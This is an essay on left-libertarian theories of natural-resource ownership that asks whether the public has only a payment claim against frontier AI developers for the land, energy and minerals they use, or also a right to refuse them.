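# Left-libertarian ownership of natural resources and the public's claim over what AI consumes

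## Self-ownership, shared natural resources and the question about AI

Left-libertarianism is a family of theories of justice according to which each person fully owns herself, and natural resources such as land, minerals and air belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Right-libertarians, whose views are better known, agree about self-ownership but think that the first person to claim or work an unowned natural resource can come to own it outright, without asking anyone or paying anyone much.

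The theory bears on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of training and running them. Companies that do this work use a great deal of land, energy and metal. If nature belongs to everyone, everyone may have a property claim on those companies. The companies might owe the public money for what they take, and the public might also have the right to refuse to let them take it. The leading left-libertarians mostly favour the claim to money, so their theory is a less promising basis for stopping frontier AI work than it first appears.

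### Self-ownership

The English philosopher John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise* of 1689 that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* explains the appeal of this idea by pointing out that some ways of treating a person are permissible only with her consent. A boxing match and an assault, for example, may involve the same punches, but the boxers have agreed to them.

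Many modern libertarians make the stronger claim that a person owns herself as fully as anyone can own a thing. *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* (Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, 2005) divides full ownership into five kinds of right. The full owner of a car, for example, has control rights, so she may drive it and nobody else may without her permission. If somebody does, she has a right to compensation. She has enforcement rights, so she may stop a thief or make him pay what he owes. She may transfer her rights by sale, rental, gift or loan. Finally, she has an immunity, which means that nobody can take any of these rights from her without her consent. Full self-ownership consists of the same five rights, held over one's own body and powers.

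Vallentyne and colleagues define "use" broadly, counting every physical impact on a thing, including effects that nobody foresaw, though they also allow a looser version of self-ownership that permits some remote or trivial incursions. Even under the broad definition, everyone can have full control rights at once without conflict. The owner of a hammer needs nobody's permission simply to swing it, but if it hits another person's car, she has also used the car, and for that she needs the car owner's consent.

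They were replying to Barbara Fried, who had suggested that self-ownership has no determinate content, and they concede part of her point. If victims of trespass can claim very heavy damages, trespassers' own property becomes less secure, so no single mix of compensation, enforcement and immunity rights is the strongest. Control rights do not trade off against one another in this way, and they form the core of self-ownership.

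Ownership on this account is a bundle of rights. A person can hold some of the rights over a thing without holding the rest, and in principle a public can too. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, added a sixth right, which is that a full owner owes no rent or user fee merely for having the thing. Left-libertarians grant people that immunity over their own bodies but withhold it over land and ore, at least from anyone who takes more than a fair share.

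Full self-ownership has consequences that most people reject. Vallentyne accepts that on his view it is unjust to injure one person slightly to save millions, though he adds that decent people would typically do it and would then owe the victim compensation. Someone can believe in shared natural resources without accepting full self-ownership, because the two halves of left-libertarianism are logically separate. Full self-ownership is also compatible with very unequal land ownership, so the case for sharing natural resources needs a separate argument.

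### Natural resources and the Lockean proviso

Vallentyne and colleagues define a natural resource as a thing that has no moral standing (because it is not sentient, for example) and that no agent other than God has transformed. Land, seas, air and minerals qualify in their original state, while chairs, buildings and fields cleared for farming are artefacts. Making any artefact uses natural resources at some stage, so the title to a copper wire depends in part on whether somebody acquired the ore rightly.

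Locke's account of how a person can rightly acquire natural resources such as ore starts from the belief that God gave the earth to mankind in common. He argued that a person who gathers acorns under an oak makes them his own by mixing his labour with them, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. A man who takes a long drink from a river, for example, injures nobody if a whole river of the same water remains. Locke insisted that the gatherer need not ask permission, because people would have starved in the midst of plenty if they had needed the consent of all mankind. He made an exception for the common land of England, which the law of the country had left common by agreement, and where nobody could enclose a plot without the consent of his fellow-commoners.

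Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the standard right-libertarian version of the proviso. Nozick was unconvinced by the argument from labour, since someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice without gaining the sea. He kept the proviso, but in a weak form. A stringent form would forbid taking a thing if others thereby lose the chance to take something for themselves, and Nozick saw that this threatens to rule out all private property. Whoever takes the last plot of good land leaves the next person nothing to take, so that taking is illegitimate. But then the previous taker left no plot that could be taken legitimately, so that taking was illegitimate too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier taking, back to the first.

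Nozick's proviso therefore requires only that nobody be made worse off by losing the free use of what is appropriated. Someone whose appropriation would breach the proviso may still go ahead if he compensates the people made worse off. The proviso somewhat restricts owners in emergencies. For example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge what he likes. Otherwise it restricts them very little, because Nozick compares people's situation with a world without private appropriation, which would be poor. He believed that a free market would not breach the proviso.

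Left-libertarians object to letting the first person to claim a resource keep the surplus. Suppose that ten people live in a valley whose only valuable natural resource is a spring, and one of them encloses it. Each of the other nine valued free access at 10 a year, while the sole right to the spring would fetch 1,000 a year at auction. On Nozick's reading of the proviso, the encloser owes each neighbour 10, or 90 in total, and keeps the rest. If he has to leave the others equal shares by value, he owes them 100 each, or 900 in total. Nobody made the spring, and Vallentyne sees no reason why the person who got there first should keep the difference. Some right-libertarians, such as Murray Rothbard, reject the proviso altogether, so in their view the encloser owes nothing.

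Vallentyne also applies the proviso to using up a resource as well as to claiming it, and he requires owners to keep satisfying it over time. For example, a division of the world between two people may be fair at first but become unfair when two more people arrive.

The egalitarian proviso is a shaky reading of Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Locke's discussion of appropriation mentions distributive shares only three times, always in connection with letting things spoil. The proviso therefore has to be defended as a claim about fairness, and the same entry raises an objection to that claim. Equal division seems right when two castaways reach an island together, but much less so when one arrives after the other has cultivated two-thirds of the island and left more than enough for a newcomer to live on. Still, this objection weakens the case for strict equality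 more than it supports Nozick, because the latecomer may have no right to half the island and yet have a right to more than bare compensation for her lost liberty to wander over it.

Nozick also challenged believers in collective property to explain why the people of a region, if they jointly own its minerals, have rights over those minerals that people elsewhere lack. Almost all left-libertarians avoid this difficulty by making all of humanity the beneficiary, but this creates another problem because humanity has no obvious representative.

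### Forms of egalitarian ownership

That nature belongs to everyone settles little until one knows which rights everyone holds. Vallentyne and colleagues name four possibilities and allow that there are many more:

- Common use: each person may use natural resources as long as she respects the self-ownership of others, but nobody may appropriate them.
- Joint ownership: any use of natural resources, or perhaps only any appropriation, needs collective approval, for instance by a majority.
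- Equal share: anyone may appropriate without asking, but must pay the members of society their per capita share of the competitive value of what she claims, which is roughly what it would fetch in an open market or auction. Steiner defends a view of this kind.
- Equal opportunity: anyone may appropriate without asking, as long as everyone still has an equally valuable opportunity for a good life. This is close to Otsuka's position.

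Under common use, a company that wanted to build on unowned land could use the land but could not fence the site against anybody else, which would be a problem if the building held expensive machines. Under joint ownership, it would at least need the other owners' approval to make the site its own. On the equal-share and equal-opportunity views, it could start building at once and would only have to make up the shortfall if it left others less than their due.

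### Consent rights and payment claims

Ordinary property law distinguishes between asking first and paying afterwards. If a woman's neighbour wants to buy her house, she can name any price or refuse to sell. But if the government wants the house in order to build a road, it can take it by eminent domain, the power of compulsory purchase. It must pay her what an official body decides the house is worth, and she cannot stop the purchase by objecting that she would never have sold at that price.

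She has a consent right against her neighbour but only a payment claim against the government. Lawyers took their terms for this distinction from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). A property rule protects an entitlement if anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder at a price they both agree on. A liability rule protects it if others may take or destroy it by paying an objectively determined value. As the house shows, one person can have both kinds of protection for the same thing, against different parties. Calabresi and Melamed think that most entitlements to most goods are mixed in this way, so the public's claim on natural resources could be mixed too.

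Of the five rights of ownership, a consent right belongs to control. A payment claim is more like the right to compensation without the control right, except that the person who pays has done nothing wrong. The difference matters a good deal to a rich developer, who can always satisfy a payment claim with enough money but needs the holder of a consent right to be willing to sell.

In Vallentyne's view, a liability rule rather than a property rule protects unowned natural resources, so people may use and appropriate them without anyone's consent, but those who take too much owe compensation.

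### The argument about AI

Developers train and run frontier AI in data centres, which occupy land and use electricity. Operators plan to generate some of that electricity on site from natural gas. The data centres' power equipment contains scarce minerals, and wireless networks carry AI services to users over the radio spectrum. Developers also train their models on text and images made by vast numbers of people, which may count as a shared resource of another sort. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency put the electricity consumption of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 1.5% of world demand. AI accounts for only part of that consumption.

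An argument for public control of frontier AI on left-libertarian lines would go as follows:

1. Frontier AI needs natural resources.
2. Natural resources belong to everyone on egalitarian terms.
3. The owners' right includes a say over how others use the resources, and not merely a claim to payment.
4. That say covers uses that put people at risk.
5. Some body may exercise it on the owners' behalf.

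If all five premises are true, that body may refuse to let a company use natural resources for risky AI development, or set conditions on their use. Without premise 3, the argument shows at most that the company owes payment for the resources it uses.

Each of the premises is open to challenge. Premise 1 is less trivial than it looks, because chips and electricity are artefacts, and the natural part of what a data centre consumes may be small. Premise 2 is the left-libertarian's own assumption, which right-libertarians deny. Locke's remark about starving and Vallentyne's liability rule both count against premise 3. For premise 4, the owner of some copper ore is clearly entitled to refuse to part with it, but it is much less clear that she keeps a say over what a machine containing her copper does years later. Premise 5 needs somebody who can speak for all the owners, who may be the whole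 of humanity. Each premise needs its own test, starting with premise 3, because if the public has only a claim to payment, most of the remaining argument is about the size of that payment.

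## Equal shares and equal opportunity as rights to payment

The two dominant theories in modern left-libertarianism are Hillel Steiner's equal-share view and Michael Otsuka and Peter Vallentyne's equal-opportunity view. Under both, someone who takes more than a fair share of natural resources generally owes the others money, whether the resources are used to grow tomatoes or to train a dangerous AI system.

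### Steiner's derivation

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, approaches natural resources through a general account of rights. He accepts the "choice theory", on which having a right means controlling another person's duty. For example, a lender has a right to repayment because she may insist on the money or forgive the debt.

It must also be possible to fulfil all the duties that go with a set of rights together, a requirement that Steiner calls compossibility. Suppose one villager has a right to a quiet evening and another has a right to rehearse with his brass band. On some evenings nobody can respect both rights. Steiner traces such conflicts to rights defined by the purpose or intended result of an action, because two purposes may require the same thing at the same time. Rights over particular things avoid this problem. If one villager owns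 the hall on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays, each can respect the other's right. Steiner concludes that any consistent set of rights is a set of property rights, or reduces to one.

Since people make all artefacts from natural resources, titles to artefacts depend on titles to nature, much as Queen Elizabeth's title to the English throne depends on William the Conqueror's. Artefacts also require labour, which Steiner assigns to the labourers because they own themselves. But people are themselves the product of their parents' labour, which seems to give parents a title to their children. Sir Robert Filmer, Locke's royalist adversary, argued that God gave Adam the human species and that an absolute monarch has since inherited it. Steiner replies that parents also use genetic information to make a child, and that this information counts as a natural resource because it came from creatures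 that were neither persons nor artefacts. The rules for natural resources can therefore limit the parents' title, and Steiner has it expire when the child grows up. He would also tax parents on the value of the genetic information they use, which would move money from families with genetically fortunate children to families without them.

Steiner bases both self-ownership and the right to natural resources on each person's right to equal freedom. Anyone who claims a natural resource ends other people's freedom to use it, and must leave them enough and as good. Once people have claimed everything, no land is left for others, so owners must give them its value instead. All owners of natural resources pay that value into a fund, ultimately a global one, and everyone everywhere receives an equal share.

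Steiner's basic rights all require others to refrain from something, such as taking too much of nature, and people who take too much owe redress. The payment therefore resembles damages, and is neither charity nor a basic right to welfare. Steiner favours paying each person's portion as an initial lump sum, because recipients can then spend or invest it to suit their own patience and appetite for risk.

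The move from equal freedom to equal value is the weakest part of the derivation. Steiner says only that a series of plausible steps leads from one to the other. People would also be equally free if anyone could use any land and nobody could own it. Vallentyne, in *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson*, concedes that several systems of rights are compatible with the greatest equal liberty, including a radical right-libertarian one and a radical left-libertarian one. He thinks the hard work is justifying one of them over the rest.

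### The objection that nature belongs to nobody

Some right-libertarians think there is nothing to share out, because natural resources start out unowned. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, quotes Edward Feser's argument that taking a thing can wrong somebody only if she has a right to it, and nobody has a right to an unowned thing. Jan Narveson, another right-libertarian, likewise describes the original world as "just stuff, devoid of moral qualities".

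Vallentyne agrees that nature starts out unowned, but he denies that this settles who may come to own it. Suppose that a woman waters a wild apple tree and goes home, and a man comes along and picks some apples. If she drives him off by force, she treats the tree as hers, and whether she wrongs him depends on whether she has acquired it. Until she does, both are at liberty to use it. The fact that the tree was unowned is consistent with the moral view that she can end his liberty simply by staking a claim, and with the view that she must also leave him a fair share. This seems right, though as Vallentyne admits, it only removes an argument against the fair-share proviso and does not supply one for it.

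In his exchange with Narveson, Vallentyne illustrates his view of how natural resources are owned with an example. A woman who owns some land outright gives it to her husband on condition that he pay each of their two adult children a third of its competitive rental value every year. Left-libertarians believe that all natural resources come with a similar condition. The children have a right to the money but little control over the land, so they cannot tell their father what to plant.

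Narveson, in *Jan Narveson's Comment on Peter Vallentyne*, answers that an owner can attach such a condition to a gift, but that nobody was in a position to attach one to the whole earth. The mother held the land free of any charge. This is a fair reply to the example. The example shows that conditional ownership is coherent, but leaves open whether ownership of natural resources is conditional.

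Narveson also argues that natural resources as such are worth nothing. In his view, they gain value only when people use them and can exchange them, so an equal share of untouched nature is worth nothing, and a claim to anything more is a claim to other people's labour. Land rent suggests otherwise. If two farmers do the same work on plots of different fertility, the more fertile plot yields more, and other farmers would pay more for it even before anyone had ploughed it. That extra payment is resource rent, the part of a price that pays for the natural resource itself and not for labour or equipment. Narveson is right that this rent exists only because people want to use the land, but those people include rival farmers, whose demand the first farmer to arrive did not create.

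Israel Kirzner thinks instead that whoever discovers a resource, or finds a valuable new use for a known one, has created it. Vallentyne believes that creators own their creations outright, so he grants that the proviso would be unnecessary in many cases if Kirzner were right, but he rejects Kirzner's premise without arguing the point. A developer could appeal to Kirzner by claiming to have discovered that an empty plain beside a gas pipeline would make a good site for a data centre. Competitive value already partly allows for this, because rivals will bid little for the plain until they learn of the new use, and the discoverer will owe little until then. After that, Kirzner would have to explain why the discoverer should keep the whole rent permanently.

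### Equal opportunity for well-being

Shares of equal value can still leave people with very unequal lives. Someone with a severe disability may get much less out of the same income than a healthy neighbour, and Vallentyne rejects the equal-share view for this reason.

Otsuka starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection that the first person on the scene could take everything and still satisfy Nozick's proviso by hiring the others for slightly more than a hunter-gatherer's living. Otsuka's own proviso lets a person acquire unowned resources if and only if she leaves enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. In *Self‐Ownership and Equality* (2003), a chapter of his book *Libertarianism without Inequality*, he says the most defensible version requires equality of opportunity for welfare. Kogelmann and Ogden (2018), in *Enough and as Good*, quote his example of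 an unowned island. If an equal share would leave one islander worse off than another because of her physical or mental constitution, and through no fault of her own, she has a claim to a larger share.

Vallentyne lets people exceed Otsuka's limit, the equal-opportunity share, but they must pay the full competitive value of the excess to those left with less than equal opportunity for well-being. He notes that Otsuka does not require competitive rent. In Vallentyne's version, only people who exceed their share have a duty to promote equality, and they need to promote it only as far as their payment efficiently can.

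Arneson (2010), in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, attacks Otsuka's version. Under Otsuka's proviso, the more able a person is, the less she may appropriate, because her abilities already give her better opportunities than others. Arneson thinks this is too close to discriminating against people for their native traits. A talented person could own herself fully but have no right to take anything beyond what she needs for bare survival, unless she helped the less talented enough. Otsuka maintains that robust self-ownership is compatible with his proviso in a wide range of circumstances. Arneson focuses on the remaining circumstances, where he thinks the proviso restricts individual freedom too much for its defender to count as a libertarian. His objection has less force against Vallentyne, who lets talented people take what they like if they pay, although they pay more than others would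 for the same land.

Defenders of the equal-opportunity view may also no longer be libertarians in any interesting sense. Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism: A Review Essay*, suspected that the whole left-libertarian position was "liberal egalitarianism in drag". Liberal egalitarians such as John Rawls argue directly for a fair distribution of the benefits of social cooperation, without going through the ownership of nature. Fried pointed out that left-libertarians kept widening the list of things to share. Steiner had added genes, and Philippe Van Parijs had suggested adding every external means to a good life, natural or produced. She also found a mismatch between taxing people for holding natural resources, on the ground that the earth belongs equally to all, and spending the proceeds on making up for unequal talents, as many left-libertarians would. Fried asked why justice would allow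 giving more to the untalented because of their lack of talent if it forbids taking more from the talented because of their talents.

Vallentyne and colleagues replied that Steiner can compensate people for poor endowments without an extra principle, because he counts genetic information as a natural resource. The others do appeal to fairness, and are happy to be called liberal egalitarians. They still think that they ask a distinctive question, which is who may acquire unowned things, and that it comes before any question about dividing what cooperation produces. Daskal (2010), in *Libertarianism Left and Right, the Lockean Proviso, and the Reformed Welfare State*, found in their reply a compelling reason for liberal egalitarians to take libertarianism seriously.

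The question does lead to different results. Territory is a natural resource, so the claim on it is global, whereas Rawls confined his strongest egalitarian principles to a single society. The basis for payment also differs, because a left-libertarian would charge a developer for the amount of natural resources it holds. A hugely profitable company that used almost no land, energy or ore would therefore owe almost nothing. Fried's criticism does not fit how left-libertarians would raise money, but it is largely correct about how Otsuka and Vallentyne would spend it.

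### The case for a liability rule

Vallentyne gives several reasons why nobody should have to ask permission before taking from nature. Every action uses some natural resource, even if only air and space, so requiring consent for all use would leave people unable to do anything without permission. If only appropriation required consent, people could gather apples freely, but others could take what they had gathered. Asking everyone is almost always impossible or very difficult. Even where asking is easy, a person who takes no more than her fair share doesn't need to. Vallentyne concludes that a liability rule rather than a property rule protects natural resources in their initial state.

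Vallentyne's reasons do not fully support this conclusion. The last one covers only people who stay within their share, and a frontier AI developer takes far more than that. Asking for consent would also not be a strange burden for a company that already applies for planning permission and grid connections, although asking all of humanity would be. Vallentyne has no separate argument about people who take too much. He interprets the proviso, as Nozick did, to let them exceed their share if they compensate the others.

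He claims only that people may appropriate without consent in a broad range of circumstances, perhaps subject to conditions. A left-libertarian could therefore require consent for very large or very dangerous takings without contradicting him, but she would need a reason for the exception, and the idea that everyone should have an equal share does not provide one.

### What a developer would owe

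Suppose that ten people, one of them an AI developer, live in a territory whose natural resources have a total rent of 100 a year, so an equal share is 10. The developer holds land, water and minerals with a rent of 40 a year, and the other nine hold the remaining 60. Under Steiner's scheme, everyone pays the rent of what they hold into the fund and draws out 10. The developer pays in 40 and draws out 10, so they owe a net 30. This raises the other nine's total from 60 to 90, or 10 each.

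Under Vallentyne's scheme, the shares depend on how well each person can live. If the developer is so healthy and talented that equal opportunity leaves him a share of only 4, he owes 36. Left-libertarians also disagree about the total, because some would count only the value of unimproved resources and others would add the value of the opportunities to improve them.

Suppose the developer replaces his data centre with a greenhouse. Rival bidders would still pay 40 a year for his holdings, so he still owes 30, even if he had been about to start a training run that would have endangered all ten people. The charge measures what the others lose by not having the resources themselves. Rival bids are a good guide to that loss, but a poor guide to what the others risk from his use of the resources. If several AI companies compete for the same sites, they may push the rent of his holdings up to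 80, in which case he would owe 66 whether he ran a data centre or a greenhouse.

Danger can affect rents indirectly, with odd results. Suppose the training run frightens people away from the neighbouring land, and the rent of the other holdings drops from 60 to 50. The total is now 90, an equal share is 9, and the developer owes 31. All ten people are worse off by 1. The developer caused the whole loss but bears only a tenth of it. A proviso that also limited destruction might make him pay for the rest, but the rule of equal shares does not.

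Fried describes a way of charging the developer much more. Vallentyne and Allan Gibbard had each suggested that society might charge what it could have obtained for natural resources if it had owned them collectively and bargained over them. As a monopolist, it could have asked for the user's full benefit. If the developer's holdings brought him 500 a year, he might have to pay close to 500. Fried objects that talented people would then pay more than others for the same resources, which she considers a strained reading of equal shares. The public would in effect be paid for permission it had no power to refuse. The charge would also still depend on profit, so the owner of a dangerous project that lost money would pay less than the owner of a profitable greenhouse.

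Kogelmann and Ogden doubt that the worse-off would benefit from egalitarian limits. In their formal model, two households, A and B, start with unclaimed land and live through a series of periods. The land yields a simple good, such as apples, and a farmed good that takes less labour to produce the longer somebody has invested in the land. In the first period, A can invest at no cost, while investment is too expensive for B. Before each later period, the household with the advantage keeps it with probability *p*, and otherwise the two change places. Under the right-libertarian rule A may claim all the land at once, whereas under the left-libertarian rule A may claim only half. The other half lies idle until B can invest in it.

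If there are only two periods, B is better off under the right-libertarian rule when investment improves the land enough or when *p* is high enough. B may do better buying very productive land from A than getting raw land for free, and if B stays disadvantaged, it never gets to use the land that the left-libertarian rule reserves for it. If there are enough periods, both households are always better off under the right-libertarian rule, because the early improvements eventually outweigh what B lost by missing the free land. Kogelmann and Ogden then let A take more than half of the land if it pays B. The result is the same, because any charge discourages A from improving all the land in the first period.

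That last result depends on how Kogelmann and Ogden model the charge, which is as a transfer whose level does not depend on competing bids. If competing bids set the charge, as Steiner and Vallentyne intend, A would presumably owe little for land that B could not yet improve, and would have little reason to leave it idle. The model also includes no investment that does harm, so it gives no reason to expect that everyone will gain from rapid appropriation when what people build on the land may be dangerous.

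Kogelmann and Ogden also restrict their conclusion to certain arguments for left-libertarianism, including those based on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unfair unless they reflect people's choices or deserts, and on Rawls's principle that social institutions should make the worst-off as well off as possible. The model is the strongest objection to Vallentyne's position. In *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, he holds that justice forbids making some people worse off when nobody gains. The model is a weaker objection to Steiner's argument from equal freedom. If A has taken land that was rightfully B's, B does not lose her claim merely because her great-grandchildren will be richer.

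### Whether a say could return

A left-libertarian who wants the public to have more than money might try to sell the developer fewer rights. Vallentyne and colleagues define the developer's payment by the value of the rights he claims over a site, and an auctioneer could leave out the right to carry out dangerous training runs. Suppose the developer's holdings then fetch only 34 a year. The total rent falls to 94 and an equal share to 9.4, so he owes 24.6 instead of 30. His payment drops by 5.4 a year, which looks like a modest price for safety.

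The missing right, however, does not stay with the public. Anyone may claim rights over natural resources without asking, so the developer could claim this one too and pay the extra 6 into the fund. The public could stop him only if it had the power to withhold the right, which is already a consent right. If a dangerous run violated other people's self-ownership, nobody would have a right to carry it out, and there would be nothing to auction. But their objection would then rest on owning their own bodies, and it would be just as strong if they had no share in the land.

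People may spend Steiner's lump sum as they please, so the other nine citizens could instead pool their shares, outbid the developer and leave the site empty. This is easier than it sounds, because their shares grow as the bidding rises. Suppose he is willing to pay up to 200 a year. If he wins at that price, the total rent is 260, an equal share is 26, and he owes the others 174. If the nine win at 200, they hold everything and owe him his share of 26. Stopping him therefore costs them the 174 they would have received plus the 26 they pay him, which comes to 200 a year, or about 22 each.

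Their fear of the training run now affects the price through their bids. Even if they stop bidding at 100, the developer owes 84 a year instead of the original 30. But their fear counts only as far as they will pay to act on it, and each of the nine would do best to let the other eight pay, because an empty site protects her whether or not she contributes. Among billions of owners, the temptation not to contribute would be much greater. The developer could also move to another site, which they would then have to buy too. Under Vallentyne's scheme, many citizens would have no payments to pool, because the money goes only to people with less than equal opportunity. A group that did succeed would have a real power to refuse the training run, but only because it was the highest bidder.

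Otsuka's proviso looks more promising for the public, because it limits what people may acquire instead of charging them for it. If the developer may acquire resources only when he leaves everyone else an equally advantageous share, then perhaps he does not own the excess at all. Steiner was once equally strict. In a passage of *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that Kogelmann and Ogden quote, he held that people have a duty not to appropriate more than an equal share, and that anyone who mixes his labour with more than that gives up his title to the labour. On his choice theory, those who hold the corresponding right could insist that the developer keep to an equal share, instead of waiting for redress. Steiner's later paper with Vallentyne and Otsuka describes a more permissive equal-share view, on which people may exceed their share if they pay.

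If the strict reading is correct and the developer's claim to the excess is void, then by Vallentyne's reasoning about unowned things, the excess stays unowned and everyone, including the developer, remains at liberty to use it. He would lose the right to keep other people off the land, and they could claim their own shares of it. But as long as the land remained unowned, none of them could order him to stop using it. He could also make his claim valid by giving up part of his holdings. He would have full control over what he kept if it was no more than his share, and if that share was large enough for a dangerous training run, the proviso would not prevent the run.

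Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, goes further and argues that nobody owns any natural resources, because every appropriation leaves others worse off in a way that the Lockean proviso forbids. *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements* contrasts two conclusions that might be drawn from this: a "Hobbesian conclusion", on which nobody has any claim against anyone else's use of resources, and an anarchist one, on which people have claims against uses that would produce an unjust distribution by luck-egalitarian standards. The anarchist conclusion comes close to giving people a say over how resources are used. They could object to a training run that would make a few developers rich at everyone else's expense. It is less clear that they could object to one that put everybody in equal danger, since a disaster that struck everyone alike would not obviously be an unequal distribution.

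## Joint ownership as a right to refuse

Joint ownership would give the public a say that it lacks under the equal-share and equal-opportunity views. If everyone owns natural resources jointly, a developer needs the other owners' permission to build a data centre and cannot pay them afterwards instead. Citizens who feared a training run could refuse permission without having to outbid the developer for the site. They would give up only what the developer would have paid for their consent.

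The best-known discussion of joint ownership comes from G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Nozick. He examined joint ownership to find out how much follows from self-ownership, not to recommend it.

### Able and Infirm

In *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) imagines a world with two inhabitants, Able and Infirm. Each owns himself, and they jointly own everything else, so neither may use the land without the other's consent. Able can grow food, while Infirm can produce nothing. Each considers only his own interests. Cohen adds that Able cannot wait for Infirm to starve and then take the land, because without food Able would die at least as soon.

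Suppose that Able can make 10 units of food a day and that each man needs 2 to live. After setting aside 4 for survival, they have 6 left to bargain over. Able can refuse to work and Infirm can refuse to let him use the land, and in either case both die. Since each has as much to lose as the other, equally skilled bargainers will split the surplus evenly, and both get 5. Able's talent earns him no more than Infirm gets, and if he learned to make 20, the surplus would rise to 16 and each would get 10.

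Suppose instead that they divide the land in half, as Steiner's view would allow, and that Able can grow 6 on his own half and 10 on the whole. Able can now live without Infirm, who still depends on him. After setting aside the 6 Able can grow alone and the 2 Infirm needs, they have only 2 left to split, so Able gets 7 and Infirm gets 3. Cohen again rules out waiting for Infirm to die, and suggests that Infirm might prevent it by making his land his burial plot. Infirm therefore gets 2 a day more from a veto over all the land than from owning half of it outright.

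Under joint ownership, Infirm gets his 5 by bargaining. Nobody taxes Able or forces him to help, which is what Nozick objects to when the state redistributes. The two end up equal although each owns himself, so self-ownership leads to inequality only when combined with an assumption about who owns the land.

### Formal and effective self-ownership

A libertarian will reply that Able does not own himself in any sense worth having, since he cannot plant a seed without Infirm's permission. Cohen accepts this. Able's self-ownership is merely formal, meaning he has the right but cannot use it unless somebody else agrees. For it to be effective, he would also need enough control over external things to live by his own choices.

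Cohen then applies the same point to capitalism. A worker with no property must find an owner who will hire him, or starve. Nozick still counts him as free, and Cohen notes that the worker must own his labour to sell it. On Cohen's reading, Nozick sees no injustice even if the worker dies because nobody will hire him, since he would have died anyway in a world without private property. A defender of capitalism can say that formal self-ownership is enough, but then Able has it too, and self-ownership is compatible with equality. If the defender instead requires self-ownership to be effective, workers without property also lack it.

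*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a reply to Cohen, objects that the two cases differ because everyone's self-ownership is always formal under joint ownership, whereas under capitalism it is formal only in the peculiar case where two people exist and one owns everything. The objection has some force, since an ordinary worker needs only one employer out of many to say yes, while someone with a thousand co-owners might need all of them to. But Cohen describes a worker looking for any propertied person willing to hire him, rather than one in a world of two people. If the worker finds no one, his self-ownership is no more use to him than Able's is to Able.

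Requiring people to pay for using natural resources can also make self-ownership merely formal if the payment is high enough. In *Left-wing libertarianism*, Spitz (2006) considers the proposal to tax away everything that people produce with natural resources. He thinks this would leave self-ownership as empty as it would be if people needed the community's consent to use anything. Left-libertarians who prefer payment to consent avoid this problem only if they keep the payment moderate.

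Cohen also reversed the story, supposing that one person owns himself and everybody else, while all of them jointly own the rest of the world. If the people he owns can exercise their rights over things, they can bargain with him much as Infirm does with Able. If they cannot, their joint ownership is merely formal. Cohen provisionally concludes that joint ownership either settles the outcome by itself or has no real force. The same would apply to an AI company. Its engineers own their labour and may have written every line of its code, but they need land and electricity for its machines, and a public with a real veto could set the terms for using both.

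Infirm uses his veto to get fed, and does not want to stop Able from working. Joint owners of the land under a data centre might also prefer a good price to an empty site. But their price would take account of danger, unlike a charge based on competitive rent. Suppose a training run is worth 10 to a developer, and the public regards the danger as equivalent to losing 4. Any price between 4 and 10 would suit both, and equal bargainers would settle on 7. If the danger were as bad as losing 12, no price would suit both, and the run would not go ahead. This assumes that the public judges the danger correctly and can bargain as if it were one person.

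### The radical version and Grunebaum's

The radical version of joint ownership requires collective consent for any use of natural resources. Vallentyne calls the idea that nobody starts out with any liberty to use nature "crazy", since people could then do nothing without permission. Spitz likewise objects that requiring unanimous consent would leave each person at the community's discretion.

Vallentyne gives an example, in discussing self-ownership, that shows what is odd about such a right. If others may kiss you only when everyone consents, you can refuse any kiss but cannot accept one on your own authority. Likewise, when joint owners must agree unanimously, each can forbid any use of a field or stream but cannot permit one alone. Such a right is useless to a person who wants to build a house, though it suits a person who only wants to prevent something, such as a dangerous training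 run.

Vallentyne attributes the less radical version, on which only appropriation needs consent, to James Grunebaum. Vallentyne's main objection is that it leaves people without security. For example, a woman who gathers apples has no right to the pile, so she can hardly plan for the winter.

A public worried about AI would lose little by moving from the radical version to Grunebaum's. A company cannot run a data centre if anyone may walk in and use the building for something else, so it needs the power to exclude others, and under Grunebaum's version it has to ask for that power. The same is true of most large industrial projects. Most of what people do in a day, such as walking across a field, doesn't require keeping others out and so would need no permission.

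The objection about security is also weaker in an established society. Its members could agree, in one decision, that everyone may keep a home, some tools and whatever food they have gathered, so they wouldn't need to vote on each item. But Vallentyne is asking what people may do initially, before any such agreement, and at that stage Grunebaum's gatherer has no secure possessions. Even afterwards, she would have her home because the others had agreed to it, and she might reasonably want a stronger title.

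A rich developer could try to protect its machines without property rights. On Vallentyne's account, others may take the gatherer's apples only if doing so violates nobody's self-ownership, so they may take apples from the pile but may not force them out of her hands. The developer could therefore post guards shoulder to shoulder around its machines, so that nobody could get in without pushing a guard aside and violating his self-ownership. This would be expensive, but it would need only the guards' consent.

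### Hospitals, hold-outs and majorities

A hospital, like a data centre, occupies land, uses electricity and contains a lot of copper. Joint owners have the same right to refuse either one, and they need not give a reason. How often they would refuse depends heavily on the voting rule.

Suppose that 1,000 people must all approve a hospital, and that each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them approve is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Even owners with no wish to obstruct the project could block it by asking for payment. If the hospital is worth 100 to the people who want to build it, and each owner asks for 1, the total is 1,000 and the hospital isn't built. Requiring unanimity among billions of owners would in effect ban nearly everything. Someone who thinks a training run might kill everybody may be glad that a single cautious owner could stop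 it, but she has to accept that the same veto would let an owner with a grudge stop the hospital.

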